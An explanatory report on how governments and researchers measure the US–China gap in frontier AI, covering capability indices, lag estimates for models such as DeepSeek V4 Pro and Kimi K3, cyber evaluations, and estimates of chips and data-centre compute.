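# Shared Public Indicators of National Frontier AI Capability

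## What a shared indicator of national AI capability is

Governments that compete in artificial intelligence want to know how far ahead or behind they are, and much of their evidence is public: test scores, chip counts, investment totals and the reports of scientific panels. These sources disagree about the gap between the United States and China. Among the estimates available in 2026, CAISI (2026), a US government testing centre, put China about eight months behind, Epoch AI, a research group, put it seven months behind on average, and Stanford HAI reported in its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) that the gap had "effectively closed". An American official who believes the two countries are level will probably feel there is no room to slow down for a safety test, whereas an eight-month lead would leave some.

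A shared indicator would be a public measurement of national AI capability that rival governments both treat as accurate enough to use. They need not draw the same conclusions from it. For example, Washington and Beijing could agree on a lag of eight months (the time between one country's best model reaching a given level and the other's reaching it) and still disagree completely about what to do next.

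### The basic terms

An AI model is a computer program that has learned from data. Its weights are the numbers that determine what it produces for a given input. In training, a developer repeatedly adjusts these weights using examples (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026).

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached by a given date. The date matters because models drop off the frontier quickly. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world on the benchmarking platform Artificial Analysis in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). It fell in the ranking because newer American models had arrived.

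An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights for download, so anyone with suitable hardware can run, test and alter it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and outsiders use the model through an app or a paid connection. American firms mostly keep their best models closed while Chinese firms have published many of theirs, so outsiders can examine Chinese models more closely than American ones. But OpenAI released an open-weight model in August 2025, and the top Chinese model in Stanford HAI's March 2026 comparison, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, was closed.

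Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI. Analysts measure it in arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) or as the equivalent number of chips of a standard type.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as competition mathematics problems or bugs to fix in real software, with a rule for scoring the answers. Once every strong model scores near the top, the benchmark no longer separates them, and researchers call it saturated. In the spring of 2026, CAISI compared three American models and one Chinese model. All four scored between 87 and 96 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, but they ranged from 41 to 78 percent on PortBench, CAISI's own test of translating software from one programming language into another.

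A capability index tries to get round this by combining results from many benchmarks into one number per model. The idea comes from exam statistics. Not every student sits every paper, but if the papers overlap enough, one can estimate the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question at the same time. In CAISI's version, the chance that model *i* solves task *j* is

p_ij = σ(θ_i − δ_j)

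where θ_i is the model's ability, δ_j is the task's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability and difficulty match. CAISI then looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the actual record of successes and failures. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out a similar method, which Epoch AI uses to combine 41 benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index.

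The units of such a scale are arbitrary. On CAISI's scale, a model 200 points above another has three times the odds of solving any given task. Epoch AI calls an index value on its own "an abstract number" and publishes curves that convert each value back into expected scores on particular tests.

### Four things that people call national capability

People who argue over which country is ahead in AI often mean different things by "ahead". The most common meaning is having the best released model. This is the easiest to measure because anyone can test a released model, and the estimates of eight months, seven months and near-parity are all based on it.

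A country's firms may also hold better models that they have not released. These models probably matter most to a government that fears surprise, but published figures cover them least. Foreign governments can learn about them only through spying and inference, and even the home government may see little. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that President Trump's executive order of June 2026 provides for voluntary government testing of advanced models in the 30 days before deployment. An American company can therefore keep a model from its own government until shortly before launch, or altogether.

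An indicator can also measure the resources for building more AI: compute, money, energy and skilled people. The United States and China appear to differ much more in these resources than in their models. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) summarises Stanford figures that put private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. The same figures show China leading in patents, publications and energy infrastructure. The investment ratio probably overstates the difference, because it excludes Chinese state funding.

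Resources also convert into capability at very different rates. In Epoch AI's data for early 2025, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took an estimated 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and Grok 3, from the American company xAI, took about 3.5 × 10^26, nearly ninety times as many. Their index scores were 139.3 and 138.7, a tie given the margins of error, so someone with only the training figures would have badly misjudged how they ranked. The comparison is a little unfair to Grok 3, though, because DeepSeek trained R1 to reason at length before answering, so R1 uses more compute each time it is used.

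The last meaning is a country's use of AI in its economy and armed forces. A country can have excellent models but use them little, or rely heavily on models built elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10 percent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. According to The Next Web, China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, a difference that chatbot tests would not reveal.

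Military use can lag behind the models too. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, judged in a 2026 report that Chinese models trailed American ones by 3 to 12 months and could already support intelligence analysis and operational planning. But their energy demands and slow response times had so far prevented wide deployment, according to the Chinese version of the report in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026).

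### Why a company's model is only loosely a nation's

Every ranking of countries by their AI models depends on assigning each model to a country. Epoch AI uses the country where the model's developer is based. This rule is reasonable but produces odd cases, such as Google's Gemini models, which appear in Epoch AI's table under both the United States and the United Kingdom.

The inputs to a model also cross borders. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply Chinese developers' training data. Developers extract these capabilities through distillation, which means training a new model to imitate the outputs of an existing one. The committee wants penalties for the practice, so it has some reason to overstate the dependence. But if it is even partly right,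 a Chinese model's score partly measures American work, and the gap on the day of the test would not show how large the gap would be if Chinese developers lost access to American models and data.

Open weights further weaken the link between a model's capability and the country that developed it. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested up to then, without DeepSeek's help by running the public weights on cloud-based chips. A US agency had full use of the model, as did anyone else with the hardware. The House committee found that firms across the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models, often in ways that are hard to track. China's capability therefore overlaps heavily with the capability available to Americans.

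Closed models have a clearer owner, but that owner is a company. A government may be able to compel the company, buy from it or only make requests, and the model's test score is the same in each case.

### Three conditions

A figure works as a shared indicator only if it measures something that matters, rivals can check it, and they accept it.

Test scores meet the first condition less well than they appear to. Stanford HAI notes that models with strong benchmark results are not always useful in practice, and reports a review that found that between 2 and 42 percent of the questions in widely used tests were invalid. Models' abilities are also very uneven. Google's Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but on a test of reading analogue clocks the best model was right about half the time, compared with 90 percent for people. Which abilities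 matter depends on who is using the indicator. A defence ministry cares about cyberattack and planning, a finance ministry cares about productivity, and a single index number may serve neither well.

A score is easiest to check when both the test and the model are public. To rule out errors in its own set-up, CAISI reran GPQA Diamond on DeepSeek V4 and reproduced the score that DeepSeek had reported. DeepSeek could not rerun PortBench to check CAISI's score, because PortBench is a held-out test, whose questions CAISI keeps private so that developers cannot train on them. This secrecy makes the score more credible to CAISI but less credible to anyone who does not already trust CAISI, and the designers of a shared test would have to decide how to balance the two.

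Acceptance of an indicator is partly political, and governments may reject a sound number if they don't consider its producer legitimate. Tony Oweke, who once negotiated on AI at the United Nations for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that a scientific body advising governments needs both scientific credibility and political legitimacy, and that such bodies lose their authority when the two fall out of balance.

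But acceptance can be tacit, because a figure can become the one that everybody quotes without any government signing anything. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) relayed Stanford's result in April, and in October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) led with a gap of around 3 percent, the smallest on record. This is thin evidence, since a Chinese newspaper has no reason to avoid repeating a flattering number. Acceptance of an unflattering number is a better test. DeepSeek concedes in its own technical paper that V4 lags the best models by roughly three to six months, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* points out. That estimate is smaller than CAISI's, but both are in months and both put V4 behind. DeepSeek is a company, however, so its concession does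 not bind Beijing.

### Who produces the figures

Six producers come up again and again:

- Epoch AI gathers benchmark results, its own and other people's, into one public collection and builds its capability index from them. Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the paper behind it.
- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models for the US government from inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. It was previously the US AI Safety Institute, as MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, recounts.
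- Stanford's AI Index is a yearly statistical report on AI from the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI).
- The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that counts the United States but not China among its members, compiles comparable statistics across countries.
- The *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, draws together research on what AI can do and what risks it carries. China is among the countries listed as nominating members of its advisory panel for 2026, and the United States is not.
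- The UN's scientific panel has 40 independent experts and published its first thematic brief in September 2026, which the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), from China's state news agency, described the panel's earlier report of July as "a shared evidence base" for member states.

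### The hope and the fear

Shared figures are meant to reduce misperception, a government's mistaken belief about what its rival can do or means to do. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, makes the closest argument. He argues that leaders who know nothing about the other side's testing and guardrails will assume it has dropped all caution in order to win, and that some mutual awareness could make the race less intense. He does not think this requires trust, which he considers unrealistic between the two powers. His argument concerns safety practices and does not automatically apply to capability, since a government reassured to learn that its rival tests models carefully may not be reassured to learn that the rival is two months behind.

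The fear is that the figures could become a scoreboard, and each new edition a reason to go faster. Some are already presented that way. CAISI announced an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek's models under a headline about their "Shortcomings and Risks", and it is hard to imagine Beijing adopting that as neutral measurement. China Daily reported the narrowing gap as national progress, while Chow (2026) wrote in July, in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, that China's advances had intensified the pressure on American rivals.

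## Measuring the gap between countries from model tests

Turning test results into a national gap takes three steps. A tester runs models from both countries on the same tasks, reduces each model's results to one ability score, and then finds how long ago the leading country's best model had the score that the trailing country's best model has now. The tester's choices at each step greatly affect the result. Depending on the tester, DeepSeek V4 Pro was either two or eight months behind the American frontier when it came out in April 2026.

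### From solved tasks to an ability score

CAISI's formula for a model's chance of solving a task is p = σ(θ − δ), where θ is ability, δ is difficulty and the S-shaped curve is σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Statisticians call this the one-parameter item response model, because each task has only one number attached to it. It is easier to follow in terms of odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

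p / (1 − p) = e^(θ − δ)

If two models attempt the same task, the ratio of their odds of success is e^(θ₁ − θ₂), which doesn't depend on the task's difficulty. A given difference in ability therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor on easy and hard tasks. This is why CAISI can put models on one scale even when they took somewhat different tests.

In the results that CAISI published in May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, on the scale where 200 points triple the odds. The difference is 460 points, and 3^(460/200) is about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 has about 12.5 times the odds of solving any given task. Each score has a margin of 28 points either way. If the two errors are independent, the true ratio probably lies between 10 and 16. (CAISI's later reports describe the scale as 400 points for a tenfold increase, which would make the ratio about 14. The tripling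 seems to be a rounded version of the same thing.)

A ratio of 12.5 can mean a large or a small gap in test scores. The formula gives GPT-5.5 a 93 percent chance of solving a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, and a 99 percent chance on one that V4 Pro solves 90 percent of the time. In CAISI's results, V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 percent on three mathematics contests and GPT-5.5 scored between 96 and 100, while on PortBench, the software translation test, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

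### How CAISI gets to eight months

CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two were held-out tests, PortBench and the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that a few outside parties may have seen. CAISI chose the tests before seeing any results. It also controlled how many tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) each model could use, and ran every model in the same agent software.

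To convert scores into a gap in months, CAISI plotted 35 models by release date and ability, as measured by 16 benchmarks, and fitted a straight line through each country's record-setting models. The American line runs about eight months ahead of the Chinese one. V4 Pro's closest American match was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

The size of the gap probably depends a lot on how the tests are weighted. CAISI gave its five domains equal weight. Cybersecurity and abstract reasoning had only one of the nine tests each, so each of those tests counts for a fifth of the total, while the three mathematics contests share a fifth. V4 Pro did badly on both, scoring 32 percent against GPT-5.5's 71 on the hacking challenges and 46 against 79 on the puzzles. Equal weighting is defensible, but a tester who cared mainly about mathematics and science would have found a much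 smaller gap in the same data.

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, both about two months old at the time. CAISI put it 199 points below Opus 4.6, which means a third of the odds. DeepSeek may explain part of this difference by having reported the benchmarks on which its model does well, since CAISI found V4 Pro weaker on tests missing from DeepSeek's paper. That can't explain all of it, because yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used scores from Artificial Analysis, which is independent of DeepSeek, and matched V4 Pro to Claude Sonnet 4.6, a lag of 2.2 months. So the choice of benchmarks can change the estimated lag by about six months even when the developer doesn't choose them.

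### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index works on whole benchmarks where CAISI's model works on single tasks, and it attaches two numbers to each benchmark. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a pseudonymous analyst's essay, explains them. The difficulty, d, is the ability a model needs to score 50 percent. The slope, s, is how sharply scores rise as ability rises. The expected score of a model with ability θ is then

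score = σ(s(θ − d))

A benchmark with a steep slope separates models well only if their abilities are close to its difficulty. A single statistical fit estimates the slopes together with the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulties, so nobody has to set the weights by hand. On Epoch AI's scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model available and measures how long it has been since the leading American model was no better, treating scores within one point as a tie. Averaged over all days between 2023 and December 2025, the lag was seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. The 14-month lag occurred in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

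A lag measured this way grows by a day each day until a new Chinese model comes out, and then drops. News coverage clusters around launches, so the lags reported in the news are probably shorter than the average.

The matching rule also has a surprisingly large effect. In the scores Epoch AI published in September 2026, V4 Pro had 149.2 points, which counted as a tie with GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 eight and a half months before V4 Pro. But GPT-5 kept the lead until October 2025, when GPT-5 Pro passed it with 150.3, so Epoch AI's rule gives V4 Pro a lag of about six and a half months. If GPT-5 Pro had scored a tenth of a point lower, it would also have counted as a tie, and the lag would have been about five months.

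CAISI and Epoch AI both matched V4 Pro to GPT-5, which is reassuring because they used partly different tests and different formulas. Epoch AI scored two other Chinese models released the same month, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, slightly higher than V4 Pro. This suggests that V4 Pro was not quite China's best model, so CAISI's estimate of eight months may slightly overstate China's lag.

### How a few index points become several months

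Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering, the frontier on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year. At that rate, one point corresponds to about 26 days of progress, and the margins of error on individual models are several points wide.

Take Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. Its score is 157.3, with a 90 percent interval from 154.7 to 159.7. One can look up when the American frontier passed each of these values:

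| Kimi K3's score | American model that passed it | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 154.7 (low end) | GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 7.1 months |
| 157.3 (best estimate) | GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 4.4 months |
| 159.7 (high end) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 2.8 months |

An uncertainty of five points in the score becomes an uncertainty of more than four months in the estimated gap. The real uncertainty is larger, because the American scores also have margins of error. A government would be unwise to react to a change of a month or two in such an estimate.

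A model's score can also change after it is first calculated, because each new batch of test results changes the fit for every model. DeepSeek-V3.2 had 144.6 points in Epoch AI's data from around the end of 2025 and 146.5 in the September 2026 data. Over the same period, the score of o3, an American model just above it, rose by only 0.3.

The number of months that each point represents can also change. Before reasoning models arrived, the frontier rose by only 6 points a year, so an 8-point gap would have meant a lag of 16 months. The same gap now means a lag of about 7 months. A country's lag in months can therefore shrink while its gap in points stays the same, because the leader is improving faster.

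### Why percentages are different

Stanford and Bloomberg Intelligence report the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound much smaller. Stanford's figure of 2.7 percent is the difference between two ratings on Arena, a website where people ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Caixin Global reports that in March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 led with 1,503 points, 2.7 percent more than China's Dola-Seed-2.0.

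The American lead is about 40 points. If a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of being preferred, as is usual for ratings of this kind, voters would prefer the American answer about 56 percent of the time. The percentage gap between the ratings means very little, because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would reduce that gap to 1.6 percent without changing the prediction for any vote.

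The same ratings can be used to estimate the lag in months. In February 2025 DeepSeek-R1 had 1,400 points, 0.4 percent behind OpenAI's o1, which puts o1 at about 1,406. The top American rating then rose by about 97 points in 13 months, or seven and a half points a month. At that pace, a 40-point gap amounts to a lag of a little over five months. This is only a rough estimate, because Arena ratings shift as the pool of models and voters changes. Still, a five-month lag is hard to reconcile with Stanford's description of the gap as "effectively closed", and it is close to the estimates from other methods. The ratings also show a wider gap in March 2026 than in February 2025.

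Votes can also understate the lead of a frontier model. People mostly ask questions that any strong model can answer, and they can't easily judge answers beyond their own expertise, so a model that is much better at hard problems may win only slightly more votes.

Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial data company, compares Chinese and US models' scores on leading benchmarks. TNW's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports that Bloomberg's analysts put Chinese models 6 percent behind in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. By October the gap was about 3 percent. Part of the narrowing is real, since GLM-5.2, a strong Chinese model, came out in June and reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding (programming in which the model works through many steps by itself).

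But a percentage gap also shrinks when both countries' models approach full marks. Suppose an American model's odds of solving a task stay at 12.5 times those of its Chinese rival while both improve. On a uniform test, the Chinese model is 43 percentage points behind when it solves half the tasks and 9 points behind when it solves 90 percent, even though its relative ability hasn't changed. To know how much of the fall from 15 percent to 3 percent was catching up, one would need to know how close the tests were to saturation.

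### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) appeared in July, three weeks after the Beijing company Z.ai released the model. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, in overall ability, a lag of six months. In cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a lag of a little over four months.

China's measured lag behind the United States shrank from eight months to six between April and June, but some of that change may come from CAISI's new mix of tests. The results for GLM-5.2 include a new hacking test, ExploitBench, but no test of abstract reasoning, which was one of V4 Pro's worst domains.

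Company and government figures also differed again. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, both at most two months old. On PortBench, which Z.ai could not have practised on, CAISI measured 42 percent for GLM-5.2 and 61 percent for Opus 4.8, while V4 Pro had earlier scored 44 percent.

Kimi K3 reopened the argument eight days later. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, who wrote that the model had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag. On the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were 37 and 7 days old.

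scaling01 worked out the lag on two indexes the day after the launch. On Artificial Analysis it was 1.2 to 1.6 months. On a preliminary version of Epoch AI's index it was 4.4 to 5.3 months, and Epoch AI's later scores leave Kimi K3 between the same two American models. The essay puts much of the difference down to the make-up of the Artificial Analysis index, where agent tasks and short coding problems carry 58 percent of the weight. It recommends Epoch AI's index for general ability and treats Artificial Analysis as a measure of everyday usefulness. This seems right for judging research strength, though a ministry that wants to know how quickly Chinese products could replace American ones might reasonably prefer the usefulness measure.

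The same essay distinguishes two meanings of "gap". A backward-looking lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level, and nearly all published figures are of this kind. A forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. An official deciding whether the country can risk a pause needs the forward-looking figure. By extending the trend lines, scaling01 estimated that by March 2027 a Chinese model would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. That would be a forward-looking lag of 11 months, about twice the backward-looking one. The forward-looking estimate is much less certain because it assumes that a straight-line trend will continue and relies on a converted score for Mythos Preview.

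The best government evidence on Kimi K3 covers only hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a joint evaluation by the British government's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The most cyber-capable models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

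The two institutes also tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one attempt out of ten, compared with six or seven for the best American models. Kimi K3 therefore looked further behind in hacking than it did in the general rankings. This evidence is limited because the institutes could run only a few tests, given how Moonshot AI was hosting the model, and they based their overall cyber score for it on ExploitBench alone.

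### Open-weight and closed models

Many published lags are between open-weight and closed models, and do not directly measure the gap between countries. The two gaps are easy to confuse because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but they only partly overlap.

Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four months on average between January and May 2026. The average difference was 8 points, which equals nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year. The measured lag is shorter mostly because Epoch AI uses a lenient rule for deciding when an open-weight model has caught up. It refits its index many times on resampled data, and counts the model as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5 percent of the refits. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the lag rose to six months. The 5 percent rule is also more lenient than the one-point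 tie Epoch AI used to compare China and the United States, so the four-month lag is not directly comparable with the seven-month lag in that comparison.

*How far behind are open models?*, a study of 17 benchmarks, put open models 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private questions and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers may be training towards the public tests, in which case indexes built from public results would overstate the capability of open-weight models. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models only four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

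In cybersecurity, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI, estimates that leading open-weight models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The estimate is a range because GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on 70 short tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on long simulated attacks. A later entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, from October 2026, puts the lag at 6 to 7 months, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model.

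The newest estimates of the general gap are shorter. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, and Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it had an Artificial Analysis score of 55. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 53. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and that Ergo, an open-weight model from Amazon, was 177 days behind.

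The gaps need separate names because these two numbers measure different things. Among open-weight models, China leads the United States by nearly three months on this measure. A closed Chinese model might be better than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so China as a whole was at most 93 days behind on the scores Raschka used.

| Gap | Estimate | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| China to US, general | Epoch AI, average for 2023–2025 | 7 months |
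| China to US, general | CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months |
| China to US, general | CAISI, GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |
| China to US, general | From Epoch AI scores, Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4.4 months (2.8 to 7.1) |
| China to US, Artificial Analysis index | scaling01, Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Open to closed, general | Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on a stricter rule) |
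| Open to closed, general | Raschka, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Open to closed, cyber | AISI, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Open to closed, cyber | Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

### What the tests leave out

All of these estimates depend on models that outsiders could test. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Counting from the earlier date would add six weeks to China's lag behind that model. Epoch AI can only score models with enough public results, and it warns that leading closed developers sometimes hold back their best models.

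Chinese developers also hold back capabilities. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot AI measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. A cyber test of the released model would therefore understate what Moonshot AI can build. Nobody outside the companies knows which country's unreleased models are further ahead of its public ones, so it is unclear whether the published lags are too long or too short.

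A score also depends on how many tokens the tester lets a model use. CAISI allowed V4 Pro one million weighted tokens on PortBench, while AISI allowed 100 million for each simulated attack. A run at AISI's limit cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro at list prices. Equal token limits are fair in one sense, but an attacker's budget is in dollars, and the same money would buy about 70 times as many tokens with V4 Pro as with Opus 4.5. The extra tokens would help only if the model didn't get stuck, as GLM-5.2 did after keeping pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of the simulated attack.

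Small details of the test set-up also affect scores. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, and without it the scores were 5 to 10 percent lower. In two reports two weeks apart, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24 percent in the joint one.

Finally, using a single ability score means assuming that a model that is better at one thing is better at everything, which is often false. In late 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on a mathematics contest (93 percent to 92) but far lower on a set of hacking challenges (40 percent to 74). When Kimi K3 came out, it was at the frontier in writing fast code for AI chips but still behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

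## Counting the chips, data centres and models each country has

Model tests only cover models that outsiders can use. A government has to look at a rival's hardware to judge what the rival is holding back or could build next year. AI chips are expensive and hard to hide completely. Chipmakers report revenue, customs officers record shipments, and data centres need cooling equipment large enough to see in satellite images.

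Most public figures on national compute come from Epoch AI, which keeps separate databases of models, chip sales, data centres and AI supercomputers. The databases count different things, and estimates of China's share of the world's compute range from 5 to 15 percent.

### Estimating training compute

The model database has 3,731 entries, which Epoch AI's staff collect from papers, company announcements, benchmarks and news coverage. Each entry gives the developer's country and, where possible, the training compute. Only 1,429 entries have a compute figure.

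Few developers publish the figure themselves, so Epoch AI usually has to estimate it. One method counts operations:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are mostly the model's weights. For each token of training text, the computer does about two operations per parameter to process the token (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

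Take Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in April 2025. It has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion of them on any one token, and only those 22 billion count. With about 36 trillion training tokens, the formula gives

6 × (2.2 × 10^10) × (3.6 × 10^13) ≈ 4.8 × 10^24

which matches the figure in Epoch AI's data. Someone who used all 235 billion parameters would get an answer nearly eleven times too high.

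The other method starts from the hardware:

FLOP ≈ chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve. Epoch AI used both methods for Llama 2-70B, an unusually well-documented model from Meta. Counting operations gave 8.4 × 10^23, and the hardware method, with 40 percent utilisation, gave 7.7 × 10^23. At the same utilisation, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about two weeks to train Qwen3-235B.

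For closed models, outsiders usually lack the inputs to both formulas. The database records the number of chips for 23 percent of models, the training time for 15 percent and the utilisation for 2 percent. Even open-weight developers don't always name their hardware. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* covered the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its platform in May 2026. Z.ai was the only notable lab whose documentation mentioned training on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, although press reports have widely linked DeepSeek and others to Huawei chips.

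Epoch AI gives each entry a confidence label, which describes the least certain of its compute, parameter count and dataset size. DeepSeek-R1 is "Confident" and Qwen3-235B is "Likely". GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 are "Speculative", and Epoch AI has no compute figure for Claude Opus 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The labels depend more on openness than nationality. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b is "Confident", while Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max is "Speculative". But because Chinese firms publish more of their weights, outsiders tend to know more about how much compute Chinese models took than American ones. They tend to know less about China's chips than about America's.

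### Chip sales

Chip companies rarely say how many of each chip they have sold. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's chip sales from the revenue the company reports each quarter for AI computing products. It splits that revenue among chip types using executives' comments to investors, then divides each amount by the chip's estimated price. Because the prices are uncertain, Epoch AI gives ranges with its estimates.

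Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, not counting China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.5 million, a fairly good match for a method that relies on press reports of prices.

The Chinese figures are less solid. Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer listed in Shanghai, reported selling 117,436 chips of all kinds in 2025. Epoch AI subtracted about 7,200 small chips, which it estimated from the revenue of the division that sells them, and was left with about 110,000 of Cambricon's main AI chip. Each of these is worth roughly a quarter of an H100, so the total is about 29,000 H100-equivalents. (An H100-equivalent is the standard unit in these databases. It compares chips by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision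 format that developers now use for much of their training.)

Huawei, China's largest chipmaker, makes far more chips than Cambricon, but Epoch AI has to rely on outside analysts for the numbers. It estimates that Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, equivalent to 530,000 H100s. The US Commerce Department's public figure is 200,000 chips, a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI suspects that the department counted only chips made entirely within China, but nobody has confirmed this.

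### Data centres

Epoch AI estimates the compute at a site from satellite images, building and air-quality permits, and company statements. The cooling equipment is often the best clue. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the number and size of the fans on a building show roughly how much power the chips inside can draw. Epoch AI then works out which chips the owner was probably buying at the time, and divides the total power by the power each chip needs to estimate how many there are.

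Analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, and estimated its cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook one type of cooler for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Epoch AI believes that 80 percent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

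The database mostly covers American sites. On 3 December 2026 it included an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. That interval is too wide to calculate a country's share of world compute from the database. The method also works less well where local governments don't put permits online.

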